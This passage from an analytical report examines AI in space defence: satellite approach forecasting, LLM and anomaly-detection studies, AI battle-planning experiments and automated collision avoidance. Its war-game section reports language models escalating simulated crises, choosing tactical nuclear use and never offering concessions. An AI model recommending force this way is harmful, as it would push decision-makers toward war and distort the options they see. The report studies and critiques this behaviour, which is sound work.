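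A defender may also need to predict what an event will cause, such as the debris field after a collision. Software estimates how many fragments there are and how fast they fly apart, then forecasts each one's path. The first estimate is rough, but how fragments spread is well understood. In a nearly circular orbit, a fragment thrown forwards or backwards at a given speed drifts away along the orbit at about three times that speed. At 10 metres a second, it drifts about 2,600 kilometres a day and takes 17 days to drift all the way around a low orbit. At 100 metres a second, this takes less than two days. A forecaster can therefore predict early which band of altitudes will be dangerous, but not where each fragment will be. No one steers the fragments, so the forecast improves as radars track them.

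### How quickly a position forecast goes out of date

The table gives the 95th-percentile forecast errors that Buitrago Montenegro measured for the two satellites in periods without manoeuvres. The last column gives the error in the position of one satellite relative to the other.

| Days ahead | ICEYE-X36 | Cosmos 2612 | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 km | 0.32 km | 0.44 km |
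| 1 | 1.04 km | 0.76 km | 1.28 km |
| 2 | 2.65 km | 1.52 km | 3.05 km |
| 3 | 5.49 km | 2.93 km | 6.23 km |
| 5 | 16.0 km | 8.33 km | 18.0 km |
| 7 | 32.1 km | 21.2 km | 38.4 km |
| 10 | 73.6 km | 47.5 km | 87.6 km |
| 14 | 175 km | 120 km | 213 km |

Over the two weeks, the relative error grows roughly with the square of time. One reason is that a small mistake about air resistance makes the predicted speed a little more wrong every day. If a forecast made a week ahead has the satellites passing 30 kilometres apart, they could therefore still collide. The figures come from only two satellites over about five months, and armed forces with their own radars can probably make more accurate forecasts than the public records allow.

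However, more accurate records would not have given earlier warning of the October encounter. The forecasts from about three and five days ahead put the satellites roughly 340 kilometres apart, with expected errors of only 7 and 21 kilometres respectively. They were sound forecasts of what would have happened if Cosmos 2612 had stopped manoeuvring. By the time a forecast showed the encounter, Cosmos 2612 was already within 5 kilometres of its target.

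### The warning that Cosmos 2612 gave

The manoeuvres themselves gave earlier warning. For each one, the table gives the time from the first orbital record after the manoeuvre was complete to the closest approach, at 06:33 UTC on 18 October. Because a weapon might work from further away, the table also gives the time until Cosmos 2612 settled within 5 kilometres, at 14:15 on 16 October.

| Manoeuvre | Complete by (UTC) | Change in speed | Time until within 5 km | Time until closest approach |
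|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the tilt of ICEYE-X36's orbit | 16 May, 17:05 | 117.4 m/s | 153 days | 155 days |
| Climbing to a drift orbit | 30 September, 16:22 | 25.5 m/s | 15.9 days | 17.6 days |
| Matching the altitude of ICEYE-X36 | 12 October, 22:39 | 26.8 m/s | 3.7 days | 5.3 days |

In May an observer could tell that Russia had used a lot of fuel to reach this orbital plane, the flat surface in which a satellite circles the Earth. It was much less clear whether any satellite would approach, or which one. According to Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite*, a 22 May report by the analytics firm Integrity ISR named four Russian satellites that had moved towards ICEYE-X36. But Bug's *Ruski vojni sateliti prate radarski satelit koji Ukrajini dostavlja podatke* notes that other sources confirmed fewer, and that some experts doubted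 they were following ICEYE's satellite. Accounts of the passes on 29 May also differed. Bug gives distances of 13 to 18 kilometres for Cosmos 2613, while Supercluster reported that the tracking company COMSPOC estimated 43 kilometres for a pass by Cosmos 2614.

Based on earlier cases, an observer would have expected Cosmos 2612 to pass by occasionally at a distance, not to stay within a kilometre for hours. GeekWeek's *Uśpiona broń antysatelitarna Rosjan jest już na orbicie?* (2025) reports that Marco Langbroek, the Dutch satellite tracker, counted four occasions in five years when Russia had put a satellite in the same orbital plane as an American reconnaissance satellite. An earlier reconstruction cited by Buitrago Montenegro found repeated approaches at distances of tens of kilometres in two of those cases. RUSI did warn in June that the Russian satellites could begin a close approach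 with "relatively little warning". Cosmos 2612 then made no large manoeuvre for four and a half months, long enough for many people to dismiss an alarm raised in May as false.

The climb on 30 September took Cosmos 2612 away from its target's altitude. A satellite in a higher orbit falls behind one below it at a speed that depends on the difference in height:

drift speed = 1.5 × n × height difference

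Here n is the angle the satellite travels around the Earth each second, about 0.0011 radians in this orbit. A difference of 47.5 kilometres gives about 78 metres a second, enough for Cosmos 2612 to fall a full lap behind every six and a half days. An observer could have calculated that it would pass about 54 kilometres from ICEYE-X36 on 5 and 12 October, and that each pass gave it a chance to lower its orbit and end up nearby. But the climb was also consistent with a satellite leaving, or spacing itself out from its companions. Buitrago Montenegro can call the climb a step in the approach because the later steps are known.

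The descent of 10 to 12 October was much more informative. It left Cosmos 2612 in almost the same orbit as ICEYE-X36, about 454 kilometres behind, with a relative speed of only 0.7 metres a second. A simple flyby would not have required matching the target's altitude so exactly. On 15 October the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published a warning that Cosmos 2612 was on course to come close to ICEYE-X36, according to The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026). Analysts at the US-based ISR Institute said in the same week that a close approach could happen in the coming weeks, The Straits Times reported. These forecasts are better evidence of predictability than any reconstruction, because the analysts made them before they knew the outcome. But judging the analysts' skill would also require knowing how many similar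 warnings were not followed by a close approach.

After 12 October, Russia largely controlled how much time remained. Cosmos 2612 closed the gap by dropping about 2.4 kilometres below its target, which by the formula above gains about 340 kilometres a day. A drop of 10 kilometres would have closed the 454-kilometre gap in under eight hours. Leaving the shared orbit and rejoining it would have taken a total velocity change of about 11 metres a second, and Cosmos 2612 had already used at least 170 metres a second.

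Someone relying on public records might have noticed such a dash only after it was over, because the records for Cosmos 2612 were typically eight hours apart and occasionally about a day apart. Detection can take far longer. According to *See a Russian inspector satellite get up close and personal*, the French company Aldoria alerted satellite operators in May 2024 to a "sudden close approach" by the Russian satellite Luch-2 in geostationary orbit, but the manoeuvre had taken place on 12 April.

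### Can language models work out why a satellite moved?

The analysts who gave warning in October considered both orbits and politics, including ICEYE's work for Ukraine. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, might be able to do the same because they can read reports alongside numbers. *AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 133 simulated scenarios that range from routine station-keeping to anti-satellite attacks. Each scenario combines noisy orbital data with invented reports, from official statements to social media rumours, and some of the reports contradict one another.

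The researchers asked the models 399 questions. In 66 of them, the models had to identify what the satellite was doing, such as station-keeping, approaching for a rendezvous or attacking. In another 92 they had to judge how threatening the behaviour was, and in 241 they had to calculate a physical quantity, such as the size of a manoeuvre. The table gives the share of correct answers and, for the calculations, the median error as a percentage of the true value. The last column shows how many of the 241 calculations produced a number that the scoring software could compare with the right answer.

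| Model and size | Purpose correct | Threat correct | Median error in calculations | Calculations scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 67.7% | 49.4% | 0.5% | 111 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 64.6% | 59.1% | 1.0% | 136 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 56.3% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 60 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 56.9% | 46.7% | 85% | 135 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 38.1% | 45.5% | 5.0% | 85 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 19.7% | 18.5% | 99% | 125 |

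The best models could often calculate a manoeuvre accurately and still misjudge its purpose or the threat it posed. Prompts that made the models check each step of their reasoning also helped more with the calculations than with these judgements. With the smaller Qwen3, the prompts cut the median error from 5.0% to 1.6%, but accuracy on purpose rose only from 38.1% to 38.5%, and accuracy on threat fell slightly. QwQ's perfect median is less impressive because Liu and colleagues found that the model often repeated values already given in the scenario.

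The models' ranking on questions about purpose is also fragile. The scores leave out questions a model didn't answer, and the top two scores are consistent with 42 correct answers out of 62 for Qwen3 and 42 out of 65 for GPT-OSS. If so, Qwen3 ranked first without answering more questions correctly than GPT-OSS. With so few questions, Qwen3's score is also uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

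Liu and colleagues chose small models because a satellite could not carry the computers that larger ones need. Their scores therefore don't show how well the much larger models of 2026 could perform on the ground. They acknowledge that no human experts answered the same questions, so we don't know whether a trained analyst would score above or below 68%. They also did not include deliberate deception or campaigns that unfold over months, both of which would matter in a case like Cosmos 2612.

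AstroMind's "intent" questions are also mostly about what kind of manoeuvre has taken place, and the scenario's designers set the correct answers in advance. Recognising a rendezvous in progress is useful, but it is a different task from predicting one five months ahead.

### Russian satellites before the invasion of Ukraine

A defender might get earlier warning by watching a whole fleet for unusual behaviour. *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger, 2025) looked for such a signal in the period before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The researchers studied 2,544 Russian objects, excluding known debris, and trained a separate neural network on each object's public orbital records. Each network learned to compress the six numbers that describe an orbit and then reconstruct them. If it reconstructed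 any of the six unusually badly, the researchers counted the record as an anomaly.

| Period | Records flagged as anomalies |
|---|---|
| 24 February to 23 August 2021 (baseline) | 0.19% |
| 24 August 2021 to 24 February 2022 (before the invasion) | 3.01% |
| 25 February 2022 to 24 February 2024 (after the invasion) | 27.83% |

Kurtenbach and colleagues treat the rise in anomalies before the invasion, from 1,634 to 26,536, as strong evidence that Russian satellites were behaving differently. But they trained the networks on records up to 23 August 2021, so the training data include the baseline half-year. A network normally reconstructs records it was trained on better than new ones, so some increase after 23 August was likely even if Russia had done nothing new. The largest jump came in September, the first full month of new data.

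This explanation also fits the much higher rate after the invasion. Air resistance and the pull of the Earth's uneven shape slowly change orbits without any command, so the orbits differ more and more from those a network learned. Kurtenbach and colleagues see the increase as a transformation of military activity in space, but it could also come from a network that nobody retrained for two and a half years.

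The study was also not limited to working satellites, so an object that can no longer manoeuvre could still add to the count. One group of satellites stood out for a sudden increase in orbits per day just before the invasion. Most of that signal came from SamSat-218D, a small educational satellite built by a Russian university. Air resistance produces the same pattern as it lowers a satellite's orbit.

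The statistical test gives an extremely low probability that chance explains the difference, but it treats 1.7 million records as independent, although consecutive records of one satellite are closely related and a single drifting orbit can produce hundreds of anomalies. The test also does not distinguish preparation for war from ageing networks.

The study may also be biased by hindsight, because the researchers knew the date of the invasion and chose to examine the six months before it. Across six orbital measurements and several types of mission, some were bound to change in that period, and it is easy to read a military purpose into those changes. A fairer test would train the same networks on data up to, for example, August 2018 and check whether anomalies also jumped that September, when no invasion followed. Another would repeat the analysis for a country that was not preparing for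 war. Until someone runs such tests, the study is weak evidence that satellites' orbits can give warning of an invasion.

### How much time each threat leaves

Supporters of autonomous defence often argue that humans are too slow. The table compares the shortest plausible times between the start of an attack and its effect. The times are simple calculations from distance and speed, except for the approach by Cosmos 2612, which was observed.

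| Threat | Time from start to effect |
|---|---|
| Satellite closing from 454 km behind in the same orbit | About 36 hours for Cosmos 2612; under 8 hours with a larger burn |
| Missile from the ground to geostationary orbit | About 5 hours |
| Missile from the ground to a satellite at 550 km | About 6 minutes |
| Projectile from a nearby satellite | 54 to 71 seconds from 10 km; 5 to 7 seconds from 1 km |
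| Laser or jammer on the ground | 0.002 seconds to 550 km; 0.12 seconds to geostationary orbit |
| Cyber attack | Possibly under a second once triggered, after preparation that may take months |

The missile times assume a path that only just reaches the target's altitude, so a more powerful missile would arrive sooner. They also leave out engine burn time. The projectile speed comes from a Russian test in July 2020, when a small object separated from Cosmos 2543 at 140 to 186 metres a second, according to The Space Review.

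The first sign of a laser or jamming attack is usually its effect, so neither AI nor a person can react before the attack starts, and protection has to be in place already. CSIS's *Russia Threatens to Target Commercial Satellites* lists data encryption and filters that block certain lasers among the passive defences, and neither requires a decision during an attack. Once an attack has begun, automation can limit the damage. An automatic shutter could save a sensor that a laser would ruin before an operator looked at the screen. If an operator takes two minutes to switch away from a jammed frequency, the satellite's users usually lose two minutes of service.

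Speed also matters when a cyber attack spreads between computers, because software can disconnect a machine faster than a person can. But an intruder may have been inside the network for months, and investigating how they got in takes much longer than a few seconds.

People have less than the full six minutes to respond to a missile aimed at low orbit, because sensors must first detect the launch and identify the likely target, and a dodge needs time to take effect. A satellite that changes its speed by 1 metre a second two minutes before impact will end up only about 120 metres from where it would otherwise have been, and a guided missile may correct for that. A person could approve a prepared manoeuvre in this time but could hardly consider several options. The five hours available in geostationary orbit are enough time to discuss them.

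An approaching satellite usually leaves hours or days to respond, so the claim that humans are too slow is weakest in this case. Once the satellite arrives, the time can be much shorter. From a kilometre away, a projectile like the one Russia released in 2020 would leave about enough time to read a warning message, and a jammer would leave none. A defender who wants a person to make the decision therefore has to make it while the other satellite is still hundreds of kilometres away and its purpose is uncertain, and a faster computer does little to resolve that uncertainty.

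## What happens when AI proposes the response?

A defender who has spotted an approaching satellite and estimated the time left still has to decide what to do. An AI system can draw up response options in seconds, and the best tool in one US Air Force experiment made fewer errors than the human planners. But how an AI system ranks the options depends on the goal people give it and on estimates of how the opponent will react, which are much harder to check than a weapon's range or a satellite's fuel.

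### How a system produces options

The system starts with a goal, a set of constraints and an assessment of the situation. The goal might be to keep a communications service running. The constraints include the fuel on board, the time available and the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when its forces may use force. The assessment comes from the identification, classification and prediction roles. If the system has mistaken an inspection for an attack, it may propose responses that would be sensible if the attack were real.

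AI can generate candidate responses in several ways. A search program tries many combinations of actions and keeps those that meet the constraints. This suits manoeuvres, because the program can calculate where each burn would take the satellite. A simulation runs each option many times under different assumptions, including assumptions about the opponent. Hayden and colleagues suggest agent-based models, in which simulated decision-makers pursue their own goals, and game theory, which sets out what each side stands to gain or lose.

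In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn the most reward. The system can then respond very quickly to situations like those it was trained on. But its designers choose the reward before training, so a commander who wants a different balance between safety and restraint may need to have it retrained.

A large language model can read orders and intelligence reports and write response options in ordinary language. It may suggest a step that no engineer thought to list, such as a private call to the other government. It may also suggest a burn that the satellite lacks the fuel for, so a separate program should check the physics.

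*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes how several AI programs could share this work in the Brazilian armed forces. A coordinating program splits a request into tasks and passes them to specialised programs, each with access to only some of the data. In air and space, these programs might recommend evasive manoeuvres or a new task for surveillance sensors. Each recommendation comes with the evidence behind it, so a person can check it against the rules of engagement. The programs only suggest and prioritise, and a person must approve anything that would affect a weapon. Braga and colleagues have not built or tested the design.

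Once the system has a list of candidate responses, it removes those that break a constraint and ranks the rest. Designers can treat a rule of engagement as a filter, which removes a forbidden strike however useful it would be, or as a penalty, which only lowers the strike's score. With a penalty, a large enough expected benefit could still put the forbidden strike at the top of the list. The risk of escalation is a matter of degree, so designers are more likely to treat it as a penalty, or to set a maximum acceptable risk and filter out anything above it.

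### How the goal changes the ranking

Suppose one of Country A's satellites is trailing one of Country B's military satellites. Country B could keep watching, move its satellite away, protest publicly, jam the other satellite or strike it. The percentages in the table are invented. The second column gives the chance that Country B's satellite still works after a week, and the third gives the chance that Country A responds to Country B's action with force.

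| Option | Satellite still works | Country A answers with force | Rank: protect the satellite | Rank: avoid escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 80% | 1% | 5 | 1 |
| Move away | 90% | 3% | 3 | 2 |
| Protest publicly | 83% | 5% | 4 | 3 |
| Jam | 94% | 35% | 2 | 4 |
| Strike | 97% | 90% | 1 | 5 |

With the same estimates, striking ranks highest under one goal and lowest under the other. If the rules of engagement forbid jamming and striking before an attack, a filter removes both options, and moving the satellite away becomes the best way to protect it.

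Country B probably cares about both goals, so the system could combine them:

score = chance the satellite works − w × chance of a forceful answer

Here w is how many times worse a forceful answer would be than losing the satellite. With these numbers, striking ranks first if w is below about 0.05, jamming if it is between 0.05 and 0.13, moving away if it is between 0.13 and 5, and watching if it is higher. Choosing w is a political judgement, even if it looks like a technical setting.

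A government that fears a war might set w far above 5, which puts watching first. But this ranking assumes that a forceful answer is slightly less likely after watching (1%) than after moving away (3%). If both chances were 1%, moving away would rank above watching at any weight. Nobody has enough experience of conflict in orbit to tell 1% from 3%, so the system's ranking would depend on a difference that may not exist.

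The ranking also depends on the definition of escalation. The third column counts only force that Country A uses in response to Country B, and leaves out the initial attack that Country B feared. If an attack by Country A is the only thing that could stop the satellite from working, the total chance of force is about 21% for watching and 13% for moving away. Moving away then ranks first even if avoiding escalation is the only goal.

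A manoeuvre can also have side effects that a simple score does not capture. In one scenario imagined by Hayden and colleagues, Country B's satellite changes course slightly, and the Country A satellite trailing it follows. The AI system then orders a second manoeuvre, which happens to bring Country B's satellite close to another of Country A's. Country A stops trailing but raises its alert level because it cannot tell whether the manoeuvre is a threat. A system that measured only the distance from the trailing satellite would count this as a success.

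Options can also be useful for the information they provide. In another version of the scenario, a decision-maker alters the satellite's course slightly to find out whether the trailing is accidental. A ranking based only on safety over the next week would not count that information as a benefit.

Planners may be tempted to score courses of action by whatever is easiest to measure. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action, and warns against relying too heavily on quantitative measures. He compares such reliance to US defence secretary Robert McNamara's use of body counts in the Vietnam War. A program can calculate the distance between two satellites to within a few kilometres, but it has no comparable way to measure how Country A's leaders would react.

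### US Space Command's planning summit

US Space Command has started using AI to generate options, although the published example concerns long-term planning. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) reports that the command brought together more than 70 leaders on 18–21 November 2025 to work on its 2026 Coordinated Campaign Order. Participants gave the AI tools doctrine, manuals and other reference documents, and staff checked the output, a process one organiser called "AI generated, human curated."

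Four teams used three AI tools between them, switching tools on the second day to compare results. Each team focused on a different aspect of the campaign, such as working with allies or combining space operations with cyber and special operations. The team that considered how other forces could support Space Command produced the most options.

Oxford gives no planning times or error rates, and no comparison with a team working without AI. The summit is therefore evidence that Space Command wants to plan this way, but not that AI made the plans any better. Staff also had far more time to check the output than they would if a missile were on its way to low orbit.

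Albon (2025), in *Space Command using experimentation to field high-need capabilities*, reports that the command completed its first AI strategy in March 2025. It had also equipped its operations centre with the Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir that helps operators sift sensor data. According to Oxford, the strategy's priority areas include "integrated space fires", so the command expects AI to support the use of weapons as well as campaign planning.

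### The Air Force experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures, from three experiments it ran in 2025. In these experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams built AI tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Most of the test problems involved air warfare, but the tools did the same kind of work that a space operator might give to an AI system.

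After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the programme, told Breaking Defense that the machines' errors were "on par with human error" after a week of coding. The table gives figures for the next two experiments. The DASH 2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The DASH 3 figures come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

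| Experiment | Task | AI tools | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drawing up full courses of action | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool | About 19 minutes; 48% workable |

Official statements and officers' accounts of DASH 2 seem to conflict. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. But Claude told reporters that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that proposes an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. He partly blamed the schedule,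 which gave the developers only two weeks.

Both accounts can be true, because people make many mistakes too. In DASH 3, more than half of the human teams' options were unworkable. A tool that performs as well as those teams could be a useful assistant and still regularly propose options that would fail. The U.S. Department of War also mentions a case in which 30% of recommendations were invalid, and changing one algorithm would have reduced that to less than 10%.

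Speed makes these errors harder to manage. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, staff would have to find about 90 bad options for each problem. Even a list of 10 options may take much longer to check than to generate. If an officer needs a minute per option, a list generated in eight seconds takes about 10 minutes to check, while the human team took 16 minutes to write three options. Using AI is still faster, but by far less than the 400-fold advantage that Breaking Defense calculated from the rate at which each side produced options. Officers could save time by skipping the checks, but they would then risk choosing an invalid option.

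The 97% in DASH 3 also needs qualification, because it describes only the best tool, while the 48% describes the human participants in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the winning tool's developers had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so their software could read them. The organisers had deliberately put the human teams under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

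DASH 3 does not establish that developers had fixed the weather problem either. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but ignoring clouds is a different kind of mistake. Henley said that the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, as closed airfields or delays. A tool could handle those closures and delays and still choose the wrong sensor for a cloudy day. One officer who used the tools described some of their output as "about 80% solutions", a good starting point that still needed work.

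DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) describes a May 2026 Air Force test of a chain of tools, with Space Force personnel taking part. One tool identified and categorised objects, another matched capabilities to them and a third generated courses of action. An air battle manager said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. Ohlund reported early signs of faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way. The article gives no error rates, which would be especially useful here because a mistake by the first tool can spoil the work of the other two.

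Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle-network programmes, recommends keeping AI's tasks narrow enough that operators can sense what a good answer looks like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This advice is practical for matching weapons to targets, where officers have decades of experience, but harder to follow when predicting how another nuclear power would react to the jamming of its satellite.

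### Early war games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, tested how readily language models escalate simulated crises. Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, made military or foreign-policy decisions for invented nations in scenarios involving invasions and cyberattacks. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models.

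Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, also in 2024, compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) states only that the models' responses can be more aggressive. Both papers note that the models' choices changed with the scenario.

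### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne tested more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that were described in words and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side that suffered the accident knew about it.

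The table gives the share of games in which each model reached four levels of nuclear escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column are based on few cases. They are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so 7% is a single case. In the main account, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to the accident rule, which raised less extreme nuclear actions to the maximum. Some footnotes instead describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice. The main account is probably more reliable because it gives the action the model originally selected in each case. By that account, Gemini made the only deliberate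 choice of all-out war.

No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the 30 possible actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. They also responded to threats with counter-escalation more often than compliance. An AI adviser with the same tendencies could distort a decision without ever recommending a nuclear strike, because leaving out concessions makes a moderate use of force look like the mildest option.

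GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline (a fixed final turn). Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. The deadline was also the point at which a losing side's defeat became permanent. We can't infer from these results how a model would respond if an operator had six minutes before a missile reached a satellite.

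### A larger test with single decisions

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler format with far more repetition. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and whether the text stressed a threat to the country's survival. They gave every version to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

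Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to these scenarios. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. That share averaged about 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences between the two countries' nuclear policies. Adding sentences about national survival and a strategic strike raised the share by at most 8 percentage points.

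This is far below the rate of nuclear use in Payne's games, partly because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

The actual figures were 64% to 86%, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. In Payne's games, the models also played national leaders who could win or lose and faced an opponent that was escalating too. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time.

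The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

### Do the games reflect the models or the scenarios?

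Critics can object that these results reflect the design of the games more than how an AI adviser would behave in a real crisis. Casting a model as the leader of a nuclear power, with a rival and a long list of weapons, makes escalation likely. The change in GPT-5.2's behavior between open-ended games and those with deadlines supports this objection. Jensen and colleagues also acknowledge that their fixed options left out private signals, consultation with allies and requests for more information, all of which a real adviser might recommend. They didn't ask human experts the same questions, so we can't tell whether a nuclear-option rate of 8% or 23% is high. Their list also has no separate option for an action as limited as jamming a satellite.

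One reply is that AI advisers in real use would also work from prompts and scenarios. Staff would have to write instructions, describe the crisis and perhaps list the permitted responses, so a model that is sensitive to these choices in a game may be sensitive to them in an operations centre. Nor can the scenario explain every difference. Models that received identical questions recommended nuclear options at very different rates, and the same model often changed its answer when the researchers asked again. Some of that instability comes from the test itself, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that adds randomness to the answers. But the models only slightly preferred particular positions in the list, so the shuffling probably explains little of it.

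The reply is more convincing as an argument about reliability than about aggression. These games cannot show reliably how often an AI system would recommend a strike in orbit, so designers should not put the games' percentages into a ranking formula. But the games give commanders good reason to distrust a single answer. Before relying on such a system, a military could run it repeatedly on the same satellite crisis, with the instructions and data it would use in practice, and check whether it ranks the same option first each time.

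## When should a machine act without a further order?

An unreliable recommendation does limited harm if an officer reads it before anyone acts on it. In the fifth role, directing action, the AI system carries out its own choice. A person has still given the order, but did so in advance by authorising the action under stated conditions (pre-delegation). Satellites already avoid debris this way, and it works well. The case for automatic retaliation is much weaker, because a mistake could start a war and speed is rarely necessary.

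### Six actions, from rerouting to retaliation

The table orders six actions roughly by how much they affect others. Pre-delegation is easiest to defend when a mistake would do little harm and waiting for a person would make the action useless.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Cost of a mistake | Does delay defeat its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging one's own network | Usually | Slower or interrupted service | Often, because users lose service in the meantime |
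| Dodging | Partly; the satellite can return but the fuel is gone | Fuel, lost working time, perhaps a new close pass | Yes, if a collision is near |
| Warning another operator or government | No, though the sender can correct it | From a wasted message to a false accusation | Sometimes |
| Jamming or dazzling | The interference usually stops, but its consequences may not | Harm to an innocent user, perhaps a hostile response | Yes, if it is meant to stop an attack in progress |
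| Destroying an object | No | Permanent loss, debris, perhaps war | Only if the object is about to do harm |
| Retaliating after an attack | Depends on the means | Harm to a state that did nothing, perhaps war | Rarely |

The last column separates defence from retaliation even when the physical action is the same. Suppose a foreign satellite is jamming a communications relay. Jamming the satellite's control link might stop the attack and restore the relay's service, so delay matters. Once the attack is over, jamming one of the attacker's satellites is retaliation. It restores no service and would do as much harm a week later, when investigators may know more about who was responsible. A government that waits too long may look unwilling to respond, but that is a reason to act within days or weeks rather than seconds.

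Warnings vary in risk more than the table suggests. A machine can safely tell two operators that their satellites will pass close to each other, and operators already receive such notices through Space-Track.org, a US military website. If a machine accuses a government of preparing an attack, the machine's owner can retract the message, but the accused government may already have raised its alert level.

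Reversible attacks are so common that automatic jamming in response would be hard to contain. US officials say jamming, dazzling and cyberattacks happen daily or almost daily, according to Military Times. A machine allowed to jam back each time would do so almost every day, and it would eventually respond to accidental interference. Switching to another frequency is a better task to automate because it can often restore service without affecting anyone else.

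### How Starlink satellites avoid collisions

SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites already use an onboard system to avoid collisions automatically. In a report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) counted 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres by its first-generation satellites and 142,015 by its second generation between December 2025 and May 2026. Together, that is about one every 76 seconds, too many for any team of people to deliberate over each one.

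Under SpaceX's main rule, a satellite moves if the probability of a collision is above 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. At that threshold, only about one manoeuvre in 3.3 million would prevent a real collision. Nearly all of the manoeuvres are therefore unnecessary in hindsight, but SpaceX can accept that because each one takes so few resources. A weapon that fired at the same threshold would destroy millions of harmless objects for every real threat.

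SpaceX also reported 22 events in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. In 19 of them, the predictions for the other object were late, inconsistent or inaccurate. Five of those 19 involved the same poorly tracked object, and another involved a manoeuvring Russian satellite whose operator had not shared its planned path. The other three of the 22 events happened when an outage at Space-Track.org delayed a warning. These are the company's own figures, and few other operators publish anything comparable.

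Manoeuvre totals are a poor measure of danger in orbit. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* puts the number of manoeuvres over the past year at more than 355,000, over three times the 2024 figure. But de Selding, writing about an earlier half-year in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, pointed out that SpaceX had lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, so its satellites would have moved more often even if the risk had stayed the same.

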